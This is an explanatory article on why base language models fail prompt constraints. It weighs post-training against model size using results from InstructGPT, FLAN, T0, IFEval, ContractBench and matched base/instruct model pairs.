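# Why base language models ignore prompt constraints: the effects of instruction tuning, RLHF and model size

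## Base models, prompt constraints and the two explanations

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to shape how the model responds. A prompt constraint is an explicit requirement in the prompt on the form or content of the output, such as two paragraphs, valid JSON or no commas. A model complies when its output meets the constraints. Post-trained models usually comply, but base models often do not.

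There are two explanations for why post-trained models follow prompt constraints better than base models. The training explanation is that a base model could produce the required output but doesn't learn to respond to requests until post-training. The capacity explanation is that following a constraint is hard, and the models that manage it do so because they are larger or otherwise more capable. Everyday experience can't show which is right, because the post-trained models people compare with base models are usually also larger or newer.

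*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example of the gap between base and post-trained models. The prompt asked for two bullet points, one on a positive trend in the employment market and one on a negative trend, each starting with a hyphen and a capital letter and ending with a period. Three paragraphs of a news report about unemployment claims followed these instructions. GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, wrote three more paragraphs of the news report, the last of them a quotation from an economist. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after post-training, wrote two bullets. The wording is clumsy, since each bullet begins by stating that it is a bullet point, but both meet every formal requirement.

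Both models have 175 billion parameters, so size cannot explain this difference. But this is only one example, and the researchers chose five of fifteen prompts to show a range of tasks, so we can't use it to estimate how often such differences occur.

### What a base model does with a request

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the sum of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens) over the training text, that is, to make the real continuation of each document as probable as possible. To generate text, software picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

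Prompting a base model is this same operation with the user's text as the start of the document. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks who wrote "The Origin of Species" and ends with "A:". "Charles" is a probable next token because the web is full of question-and-answer lists, where answers tend to follow questions. When the prompt looks like the start of another kind of document, the model writes something else.

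GPT-3's extra paragraphs are not a failure of prediction, because a news report that has reached three paragraphs usually continues to a fourth. More generally, Ouyang and colleagues point out that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions, and pretraining optimises only the first.

Many of the odd outputs are plausible continuations of the kind of document the prompt resembles. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a definition of "serendipity" followed by "Use the word in a sentence." It wrote three more definitions, each followed by the same instruction, as in a vocabulary worksheet. A question about the stress-related "anxiety lump", tagged with the forum abbreviation ELI5 ("explain like I'm five"), produced a long web article with subheadings and a list of possible causes of anxiety and stress, from lack of sleep to money problems.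 In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), a pretrained model asked to translate "The dog runs" into French continued with "The dog runs after the cat". *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) lists the common patterns: repeating the question, inventing further questions, adding context around it, or answering in an incoherent or unhelpful way.

Base models also have difficulty stopping. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a base model generates until it produces an end-of-sequence token or runs out of context window. A document may continue after an answer is finished, so the model may continue too. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the report on the base model phi-1.5, notes that the model "typically does not stop properly". This can break a constraint like "answer in two paragraphs", because the model may write two suitable paragraphs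 and then add a third.

Base models do sometimes follow requests. The phi-1.5 report also describes the model carrying out simple instructions without instruction tuning. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a news article ending in three numbered questions, it wrote three numbered answers, one of them wrong. A plausible reason is the position of the request. The questions came at the end of the prompt, where answers were the natural continuation, while the request for bullets came at the top, with a whole news report between it and the start of GPT-3's output.

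### What post-training changes

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, continues training the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but only the response counts towards the loss, so training minimises −log p(response | instruction). Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* that the instructions can include length limits and other constraints. A model may therefore see many examples of a constraint followed by text that meets it.

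Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of outputs instead of ideal responses written by people. People compare several outputs for the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs receive higher predicted reward. When people prefer answers that follow the requested format, this training rewards the language model for following it.

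Post-training also usually introduces a chat template, a fixed arrangement of special tokens that marks which text is the user's and which is the model's. Base models take plain text, as the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes, whereas instruction-tuned models work better with the markers. In the tuning data, a response always follows the marker that opens the model's turn, which removes the ambiguity that produced the worksheet and the web article. Another marker closes the turn, so the model learns where to stop. The wording of the markers seems to matter little. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced the role names with the letters A and B, and their conclusions held.

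### What "capacity" means

Capacity here means what a network of a given size can learn and compute. Researchers usually take the parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the network) as a proxy for capacity, because developers tend to publish it and it is easy to compare.

Parameter count is an imperfect proxy for performance. Jurafsky and Martin name three main determinants of it: parameters, the amount of training text and the computation spent on training. Developers often train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run, so a recent small model can beat an older large one. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters but activates about 3 billion at a time, and either number could be called its size, depending on what one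 wants to know. Barolo also covers distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one, so two 7-billion-parameter models may have been trained in quite different ways.

For these reasons, the cleanest evidence about training comes from comparing a base model with the post-trained model of the same size made from it. GPT-3 and InstructGPT at 175 billion parameters are one such pair. Barolo shows the same contrast in the much smaller Ministral-3-3B, where the base version continued the instruction as text and the instruct version answered it.

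### Three failures that look alike

A model can fail a constraint check because it missed the request, because it failed to carry the request out, or because the check scored its output incorrectly. These causes have quite different implications for the two explanations.

In a missed request, the model does not treat the text as something to act on. GPT-3's news report is a clear example. Missed requests support the training explanation, especially if the model already has the relevant ability. Hewitt and colleagues tested for that ability by checking whether a model, given an instruction, assigned a higher probability to its proper response than to a good response to an unrelated instruction. Guessing would be right half the time. The base model Llama-2-7B ranked the proper response higher in 80.4% of cases, and its instruction-tuned version did so in 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were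 74.5% and 74.3%. The base models therefore connected instructions to answers as well as the tuned ones did, but they gave higher probability to text that was not an answer.

That is good evidence about topics but weaker evidence about constraints, because distinguishing a tiramisu recipe from a biography is much easier than distinguishing a two-paragraph recipe from a three-paragraph version of it. Hewitt and colleagues did not test the harder distinction.

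OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) had earlier proposed the general idea that post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Researchers call this elicitation, which means bringing out behaviour a model can already produce rather than teaching it something new. OpenAI argued that its post-training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, which was too little to teach the model much. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a small amount of well-targeted training can still teach a narrow skill.

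In a failed execution, the model clearly responds to the request but breaks the constraint, for example by writing 112 words when asked for exactly 100. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) studied such failures in Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. He measured how closely the reasoning text matched the rule in the prompt. For constraints that involve counting or coordinating a whole answer, that match had almost no correlation with compliance (r ≈ 0.02). For constraints on exact local form, which a single stray punctuation mark can break, the correlation was slightly negative (r ≈ −0.05). The measure is rough because it came from a model built to judge search results, but the results suggest that the reasoning can cover the rule while the final answer breaks it.

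The capacity explanation is most plausible for failed executions. They don't prove it, because a network of the same size might learn to count its sentences with more or better training. To test the explanation, researchers could give models of different sizes the same post-training and check whether larger models fail less often.

In a scoring miss, the model complies but the checker records a failure. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt demands JSON and the response is "Sure, here is the answer:" followed by flawless JSON. A person might accept this response, but a strict checker would reject it, and so would a program that has to read the output as JSON. Scoring misses support neither explanation, but in a table of results they are indistinguishable from the other two kinds of failure.

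Some outputs are hard to classify. A base model that writes two good paragraphs and then starts on a new question has arguably complied but failed to stop. If the experimenter cuts the output off at the new question, the score goes up even though the model hasn't changed.

### How IFEval checks a response

Much of the evidence on compliance comes from IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) present in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of constraint, all simple enough for a program to check, so no human or AI judge is needed. Zhou and colleagues made the prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to an ordinary task, using a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then editing the results by hand.

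The strict check runs the program on the unedited response. The loose check runs it on eight versions of the response, including the original, made by applying or skipping each of three edits: deleting markdown asterisks, deleting the first line and deleting the last line. A constraint passes the loose check if any version satisfies it.

In an invented case built around an example from Zhou and colleagues, the prompt asks for an email that mentions Friday, contains no commas and ends with "P.S. I do like the cake". The response opens with the line "Sure, here it is:", continues with a comma-free email about Friday's party, and ends with the required sentence, but with asterisks around "I do like the cake" to make it bold.

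| Constraint | Strict | Loose | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention Friday | pass | pass | The word is in the email |
| No commas | fail | pass | The only comma is in the opening line |
| End with the given phrase | fail | pass | The asterisks break the exact match |

IFEval reports two scores under both strict and loose checking. The instruction-level score is the share of individual constraints passed, here 1 of 3 under strict checking and 3 of 3 under loose. The prompt-level score counts a response as correct only if it passes every constraint in the prompt, so this response fails under strict checking and passes under loose. In the original paper, GPT-4 scored 76.9% by prompt and 83.6% by instruction under strict checking, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose.

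Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring can wrongly pass a response. For example, one that is over its word limit may pass once the program has deleted its first line. They treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one. Loose scoring also does little for base models, because deleting one line at each end can remove a preamble but can't fix an answer that runs on for another page.

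A response also passes if its form meets the constraint, whether or not the model was trying to follow it. A news report that happens to contain no commas satisfies "no commas", so even a model that ignores every request will score above zero.

### Separating size from training

The simplest design that can tell the two explanations apart uses four models: a small base model, a large base model, and the post-trained ("tuned") version of each. Ideally all four share an architecture, the same pretraining text and the same post-training recipe; the InstructGPT models, which Ouyang and colleagues trained at three sizes, come close. Write S(size, training) for the score of each model. Three quantities then matter:

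- the size effect among base models, S(large, base) − S(small, base)
- the training effect among small models, S(small, tuned) − S(small, base)
- the interaction, S(large, tuned) − S(large, base) − S(small, tuned) + S(small, base)

The interaction is the part of the result that appears only when training and size act together. It equals the training effect among large models minus the training effect among small ones, which is the same as the size effect among tuned models minus the size effect among base models. If the interaction is zero, the effect of each cause does not depend on the other.

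The following scores are invented, and stand for the percentage of prompts on which a model meets every constraint.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 50 |
| Large | 20 | 80 |

Size adds 10 points among the base models, and training adds 40 points among the small models. The interaction between size and training adds another 20 (80 − 20 − 50 + 10). These effects add up to the 70-point gap between the small base model and the large tuned one, which people tend to measure when they compare an old base model with a current assistant.

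The share of the 70 points due to size depends on whether we count training or size first. If we start from the small base model and count training first, training raises the score from 10 to 50 and size raises it from 50 to 80, so size gets 30 points, or 43%. If we count size first, size raises the score from 10 to 20 and training raises it from 20 to 80, so size gets 10 points, or 14%. The shares differ because the 20 points of interaction go to whichever cause is counted second. Averaging the two orders gives size 20 points, or 29%, but splitting the interaction evenly is a choice that doesn't follow from the data.

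There is good reason to expect model size and post-training to interact in real results. While a model is missing requests, its ability to count words or keep to a format hardly affects its score, so a large base model may score little better than a small one. Once post-training has fixed the missed requests, the remaining failures are in execution, and size may start to matter. In that case, a small size effect among base models is very weak evidence of how much size matters after tuning.

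Even the sign of the interaction between size and tuning depends on whether scores are compared as differences or as ratios. In the invented table, size adds 10 points among base models and 30 among tuned ones, so it seems to matter more after tuning. But the larger model scores 2 times as high as the smaller one among base models and only 1.6 times as high among tuned ones, so by ratio size seems to matter less after tuning. A claim that compliance is "mostly training" or "mostly scale" therefore needs all four scores beside it, along with a note of whether the comparison uses differences or ratios.

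## Experiments that trained several model sizes with and without instructions

Between 2021 and 2023, several research teams each took base models of different sizes and gave them the same post-training. The models are now obsolete, but this is the right way to separate the effects of size and training, because a single team controls both. The InstructGPT experiment is the most relevant because people also rated whether the outputs met the constraints in the prompt.

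### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues began with GPT-3 base models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They tested each size as a plain base model, as a base model with a few-shot prompt (worked examples placed before the user's request), after SFT, and after RLHF. To find the best few-shot prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour trying out prompts on GPT-3, and they kept the one whose outputs the reward model scored highest.

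The SFT data contained about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors, whom the researchers call labelers. For RLHF, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters throughout, whatever the size of the model in training. They then trained each language model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to make this quantity as large as possible:

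r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the predicted reward. π(y | x) is the probability of the response under the model in training, and π_SFT(y | x) is its probability under the SFT model. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training for the final InstructGPT models also included next-token prediction on pretraining text, which reduced the damage that PPO did to other skills.

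Labelers preferred the output of the 175B InstructGPT to that of the 175B GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and in 71% (±4) when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. From worst to best, the overall ranking was plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, SFT and PPO. In the best-known comparison, labelers preferred the output of the 1.3B InstructGPT to that of the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt.

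In the notation of the previous section, this means S(small, tuned) is greater than S(large, base). Subtracting S(small, base) from both sides shows that the training effect among small models was larger than the size effect among base models, although the large model had more than 100 times as many parameters. The comparison doesn't measure the size effect among tuned models.

Most of the test prompts came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, who would naturally write instructions, and this may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were similar. They were also similar with a new group of labelers who had produced none of the training data.

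However, labelers' preferences are only indirect evidence of whether a model follows constraints. Labelers picked the better output overall, and in the final evaluations the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An output could win because it was more accurate or because the other one was completely off task, even if it broke a length limit.

Labelers also measured compliance more directly by rating, yes or no, whether each output satisfied the constraints in the instruction, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." InstructGPT's outputs did so more often than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues pooled this result across the three model sizes because they had too little data to split it. Both groups contain the same sizes, so a difference in size can't plausibly explain the gap. But pooling hides whether training helped the 1.3B model more or less than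 the 175B model. An appendix chart plots the ratings by size without giving the values, and with so little data, any such difference read from it would be very uncertain. The InstructGPT results are therefore good evidence that training improves compliance, but only weak evidence about how much size matters after training.

Training did not remove the problem even at 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT did worse when a prompt combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also had trouble with constraints that are hard for language models, such as writing a summary in a set number of sentences. They did not measure how often either happened. These look more like failures to carry out the instructions than failures to recognize them.

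### The same models on standard benchmarks

InstructGPT's public benchmark results include a score for every combination of model size and training. They measure task performance rather than compliance, but they show how much the relative effects of size and training can depend on the task. The scores below are for prompts without worked examples.

| Benchmark | 1.3B base | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B base | 175B InstructGPT |
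|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (accuracy, %) | 59.2 | 81.2 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| DROP (F1) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 15.2 |

SST tests whether a model can tell if a snippet of text is positive or negative. Training added 22 points for the small model and almost nothing for the large one, so the interaction is strongly negative (about −22 points). The small base model was not far above guessing without examples, but scored 84.2% with 15 worked examples in the prompt. This is a clear case of elicitation, because the small model already had most of the ability before training. The large base model could do the task without examples or training.

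In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage. This is very close to what models learn to do in pretraining, and nearly all of the improvement came from increasing model size.

On DROP, a set of questions about passages, training made both models worse, and the large one lost 12 points. The main reason may be the form of the answers. The score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer such as "25 to 44", so a correct answer in a full sentence loses points. When the prompt included four more passages with their questions, the 175B InstructGPT scored 33.3 and the base model 35.3. InstructGPT had kept most of its ability to answer these questions, and the examples would have shown the expected form.

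### FLAN and the capacity conjecture

InstructGPT's researchers found that training helped at every size they tried. About half a year earlier, Google researchers had reported a quite different finding in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. Their model, FLAN, is an instruction-tuned version of LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters. They made the training data by rewriting 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten handwritten templates for each.

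The researchers tested whether a tuned model could do types of task missing from its tuning data. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters of similar tasks and left out the whole cluster they were going to test. For example, to test natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another), they tuned a model on data with no inference tasks. This is stricter than leaving out single datasets, because practice on one inference dataset could help a model do well on another.

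They also tested whether the instructions mattered, or only the practice on many tasks. In one variant, they tuned the model on bare inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. In another, they put only the names of the task and dataset before the input. Both variants did substantially worse on unseen tasks than the model tuned with natural-language instructions, so part of the benefit came from learning to connect a task's description with the task.

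To test the effect of size, the researchers instruction-tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks. They then tested the models on types of task left out of the tuning, which were inference, commonsense reasoning and questions that a model must answer from memory. Instruction tuning substantially improved the two largest models on these tasks but made the three smaller ones worse.

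*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* offers a potential explanation based on model capacity. A small model may need all of its capacity to learn the 40 tuning tasks, so it gets worse at other tasks. A large model may have enough capacity left to learn the general skill of following instructions, which carries over to new tasks.

The scores fit this account, but the experiment did not test it. If learning 40 tasks uses up an 8B model's capacity, then tuning it on 5 or 10 tasks should hurt its performance less, and tuning it on hundreds should hurt it more. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the number of tasks and found that more kinds of task generally helped, but they did not report how this effect changed with model size.

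Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found a similar split by size with a different kind of training, RLHF. Smaller models did worse on a wide range of benchmarks after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt had no worked examples, and as well as before when it had some. The pattern therefore isn't unique to FLAN, though the cause may differ.

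### Small models that gained from instruction tuning

A month after FLAN, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that tuning improved a model smaller than the 8B one that FLAN's training had harmed. They tuned T0 on 39 datasets, close to FLAN's 40 tasks, and, like FLAN, kept whole kinds of task out of the training data. Performance on the unseen tasks improved at both 11 billion and 3 billion parameters. If learning 40 tasks had used up an 8B model's capacity, a 3B model should not have been able to learn 39 datasets and a general skill as well.

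Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) used many more tasks in *The Flan Collection*. They tuned five sizes of T5, the family of models behind T0, on random subsets of between 8 and 1,836 tasks. The models range from 80 million parameters, according to *POSQA* (2023), to 11 billion. The researchers tested each size on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was not part of the tuning data. Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks. Only the smallest model peaked before the full set, and the researchers suggest that even the second-smallest may have had unused capacity.

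This is strong evidence against the idea that a few dozen tasks use up the capacity of a model with billions of parameters. It shows that small models benefit from being tuned on more tasks. But the experiment didn't include an untuned model, so it doesn't establish that tuning is better than no tuning.

Longpre and colleagues' results on tasks that were in the tuning data fit the capacity conjecture better. Scores peaked when the tuning data included around 200 tasks and then fell, and larger models peaked later and lost less. Competition for limited capacity would produce this pattern, but so might dilution, since each task makes up a smaller share of the training data as researchers add more.

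### Why the results differ

FLAN and T0 differ in several ways, and Webson and colleagues discuss two of them. The first is the architecture and pretraining of their base models. FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, is a decoder-only model like GPT-3, which reads and writes text in a single left-to-right sequence. T0's base model, T5, is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network reads the whole input and another part writes the output. T5's pretraining also consisted mostly of filling in missing pieces of text, followed by a shorter period of next-token prediction.

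This difference does seem to matter. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) compares several designs after the same tuning on T0's data. Encoder-decoder models pretrained to fill in gaps did best on unseen tasks, but they had 11 billion parameters against 4.8 billion for the decoder-only models, because the researchers matched pretraining computation rather than parameter count. A further experiment compared two decoder-only models of the same size. One was pretrained on next-token prediction for 219 billion tokens, and the other switched to filling in gaps after 168 billion tokens, for the remaining 51 billion. After identical tuning, the model that had switched did clearly better. Models with equal parameter counts can therefore gain different amounts from the same tuning, which is hard to explain by parameter count alone.

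Instruction tuning can still help small decoder-only models. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022) tuned decoder-only BLOOM models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters. Tuning improved the average score on unseen tasks even at 560 million, and the gap between tuned and base models grew with size. FLAN's results would lead us to expect that growing gap, but here tuning didn't harm the small models.

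Webson and colleagues also discuss a second difference, the variety of the prompts. T0's prompts came from 36 contributors who were told to be creative. In one prompt, the model is an administrator of the question-and-answer site Quora who has to decide whether to merge two posts. FLAN had ten templates per dataset. Variety helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because an 11B model tuned with one prompt per dataset still improved substantially on unseen tasks.

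FLAN's tuning was also very short, at 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. Sutawika and colleagues used 13 billion, roughly 50 times as many. If learning the tuning tasks crowds out other abilities in a small model, longer tuning should make the damage worse, yet the BLOOM models improved. FLAN's small models may have learned the habits of the tuning tasks but not trained for long enough to learn anything more general, though no one tested this.

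The baselines may also explain part of the disagreement. In FLAN's main results, the untuned model was given prompts designed for GPT-3, because LaMDA-PT could not handle natural instructions. The untuned T5 and BLOOM models were given the same natural-language prompts as their tuned versions, and even the 176B BLOOM model scored close to random guessing, which left little room for tuning to lower its score. An untuned model with a suitable prompt is a harder baseline to beat. If FLAN's experiment on model size also used the GPT-3 prompts for its untuned models, some of the harm to its small models would reflect this stronger baseline.

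The data mixture matters even when the architecture and size stay fixed. Longpre and colleagues tuned the 3B T5 model on the original FLAN data and got 41.4% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. Their own mixture, which added many more tasks and included worked examples in some of the prompts, raised this to 50.3%. Without reversed tasks, in which the model gets the answer and has to write the question, the score fell to 41.7%. With the full mixture, the 3B model scored slightly higher than OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model with 175 billion parameters (49.1%). This comparison shows that parameter count is a poor guide to performance when models are trained differently. It doesn't show that data can replace size, because the two models also differ in pretraining and architecture.

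Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, applied FLAN's method to more recent decoder-only models. They tuned Llama 2 on 37 of the FLAN tasks. The tuned 13B model scored well above its base version, which was close to guessing without worked examples. Most of the test tasks resembled tasks in the tuning data, so this is an easier test than FLAN's. Tuned models also tended to do well on the same tasks as base models given worked examples. This suggests that tuning mostly makes existing abilities easier to use, at least for tasks of this kind.

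The conjecture that about 40 tasks use up the capacity of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer does not fit these results, because small models gained from similar or much larger numbers of tasks when other parts of the training changed. A looser version is still plausible, in which small models have less room for more skills, so they gain less from tuning and are harmed more by poor training choices. The BLOOM results and the early peak of the smallest T5 model are both consistent with this. None of these experiments changed FLAN's 8B training setup one part at a time, so the cause of the original harm remains unknown.

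### Task accuracy and output format

FLAN's scores measure whether the model got the task right, not whether it followed a constraint on form. For classification tasks, the prompt listed the permitted answers under the heading "OPTIONS". The model had to produce one of them, which is a format constraint of a sort, but a very simple one that appeared in the same form throughout the tuning data.

In the T0 and BLOOM experiments, the model didn't have to write an answer for tasks with a fixed set of options. The researchers calculated the probability that the model assigned to each option and counted the most probable one as its answer. A model can therefore get full marks even if it would have ignored the question and continued the passage when writing freely. These scores don't measure rambling or failure to stop, which cause many constraint failures in base models.

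The training data had little to do with constraints either. When Webson and colleagues collected prompts for T0, they removed those that required explicit counting. Training on the rest could teach a model to understand a question, but it would give the model little practice at writing exactly three sentences.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well such data prepares a model for ordinary requests by tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, on a similar number from T0. Labelers rated the resulting models above plain GPT-3 but only about level with GPT-3 using the few-shot prompt. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%. All of these models had 175B parameters. The researchers attributed the difference partly to the mix of tasks, since classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their customers'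 requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

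## Released base and instruct models compared at the same size

Many developers of open models release both a base model and a post-trained "instruct" version at several sizes. Anyone can download the two and give them the same test, which is useful because few research groups can afford to post-train a whole family of large models. Qwen 2.5, for example, has both versions at seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

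The base and instruct versions of a model form a matched pair, like GPT-3 and InstructGPT at 175 billion parameters. If both get the same prompts and settings, a reliable difference between their scores must come from post-training.

The main weakness of this design is that the developer chose the post-training and often describes it only in outline. Qwen 2.5's instruct models went through supervised tuning on more than a million examples, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, then reinforcement learning. Comparing them with the base models measures the combined effect of all three stages.

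The recipe can also differ between sizes. A developer might train the small models on a large model's outputs, or use more reinforcement learning on the large ones. Matched pairs are therefore good evidence about the effect of training at a single size, but weaker evidence about how that effect changes with size.

### ContractBench

*ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested matched pairs on 33 tasks for AI agents, which are models that act by calling tools. In each task, a tool returns something that the model must use later under strict rules, such as a download link that expires or a security token that the model must send back unchanged. These rules come from an outside system rather than the user's prompt, so the tasks test compliance in a somewhat broader sense than IFEval does. As in IFEval, a program does all the checking.

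Suppose a tool issues an item o at time t₀ with a lifetime τ, and the model submits o′ at time t′. The submission is valid if

t₀ ≤ t′ < t₀ + τ and hash(o′) = hash(o)

The hash is a digital fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the item changes. In one task, the model gets three links that expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds, so it has to start with the link that expires first. In another, it has to send a link containing a 256-character string through a tool that accepts only 200 characters. Pasting the link cuts it short, so the model needs to store it and send a short reference instead.

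The model succeeds only if it satisfies every rule in the task, so a modest improvement can cause a large jump in the score. If a task had ten independent steps, raising the success rate of each from 70% to 95% would raise that of the whole task from about 3% to about 60%.

Each model attempted each task three times, for 99 runs per model. The best of the 38 models, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of its runs. The table gives the success rates (%) for all nine matched pairs.

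| Family | Size | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72B | 0 | 23.2 |
| Ministral 3 | 3B | 0 | 6.1 |
| Ministral 3 | 8B | 0 | 19.2 |
| Ministral 3 | 14B | 0 | 28.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 4B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9B | 0 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues also report a score of zero for the 14B Phi-4, which they list as a tenth base model. But Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, classify the version that Wang and colleagues name as post-trained, so it is probably another post-trained model that scored zero.

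Wang and colleagues conclude that models acquire this kind of compliance during post-training. They write that wherever they could compare the two versions, the base model scored zero and the instruct model did not. But in their own results the instruct model also scored zero in four of the nine pairs, so post-training may be necessary but isn't sufficient.

The Qwen 2.5 scores are an extreme case of interaction between size and post-training. Going from 32B to 72B adds nothing among the base models, and post-training adds nothing at 32B, so the interaction is 23.2 − 0 − 0 + 0, or all 23.2 points. The whole gain is attributed to whichever change we count second. Between the 3B and 14B Ministral models, post-training adds 6.1 points at 3B, size adds nothing among the base models, and the other 22.2 points are interaction.

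The jumps in the two Qwen families may not be due to size alone. The full results table lists one hosting service for the Qwen 2.5 instruct models up to 32B and another for the 72B model, and it shows a similar change between the 4B and 9B Qwen 3.5 instruct models. Services can differ in how they turn a model's text into a tool call, which could explain part of each jump. The three Ministral instruct models are better evidence that size matters after training, because they all ran on one service and improved steadily with size.

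The small number of tasks adds uncertainty too. Repeated runs usually gave the same result, so 99 runs provide little more information than 33. A model that fails all 33 independent tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 9% on tasks like these, so the 3B Ministral model's 6.1% is not clearly different from zero.

Size also doesn't reliably predict scores across model families. The 9B Qwen 3.5 model scored more than twice as high as the 72B Qwen 2.5 model. Llama 3.3 at 70B scored 7.1%, and DeepSeek-R1, a post-trained model with 671B parameters, scored zero.

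### Why every base model scored zero

Every ContractBench task requires tool calls, and Wang and colleagues note in an appendix that base models have no tool-call format. The base models wrote ordinary text instead, and the checker classified all their failures as "OTHER", its catch-all category.

A base model in this setup would score zero however well it could copy a token or keep track of a deadline, so its score is no evidence of whether it has those abilities. A larger base model would presumably score zero for the same reason, so the interaction calculated above is just the effect of size among instruct models. The contrast between base and instruct models is better evidence that post-training teaches models to use tools in the expected format than it is for the conclusion Wang and colleagues draw. They call it their cleanest evidence that compliance comes from post-training and not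 from parameter count.

The 4B Qwen 3.5 instruct model is more informative because it made valid tool calls. It gave up after one or two failed attempts, before it could break any of the rules, so knowing the tool-call format was not enough to succeed. The 9B model tried different tools, waited through scheduled maintenance and slowed down when a server limited its requests. Wang and colleagues call what the larger model gained restraint, though persistence seems at least as accurate.

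A fairer test of base models would include several complete examples of successful tool use in the prompt and accept any recognizable tool call. If base models still failed, we could look at where they failed and compare those errors with the instruct models'.

Another option is a benchmark that needs no tools, such as IFEval. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, the base version of Qwen2-72B scored 38.24 on IFEval, roughly half of GPT-4's score in the original IFEval paper. A large base model can therefore score well above zero when it only has to write text. Some of those passes must be accidental, though, and one score can't show how compliance changes with size among base models.

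### Three versions of GPT-5

The tool-call objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's GPT-5 series, because all three models can use tools. GPT-5 succeeded in 70.7% of ContractBench runs, GPT-5.1 in 48.5% and GPT-5.2 in 74.7%. Wang and colleagues infer from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 that all three are post-trained versions of the same pretrained model. If they are right, post-training alone lowered the score by 22 points and then raised it by 26, with no change in model size.

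This is stronger evidence about compliance than the base models' scores of zero. It also shows that more post-training doesn't always improve compliance, presumably because developers are also training for many other things.

The explanation for the drop is less certain. Wang and colleagues attribute it mainly to errors in copying text exactly, since the average score on the tasks that isolate this skill fell from 0.80 to 0.47. But there are only five such tasks, and the average fell because of two with very long strings, which GPT-5 passed in every run and GPT-5.1 failed in every run. GPT-5.1 did better on a task that involved coordinating several services, which it always passed and GPT-5 always failed.

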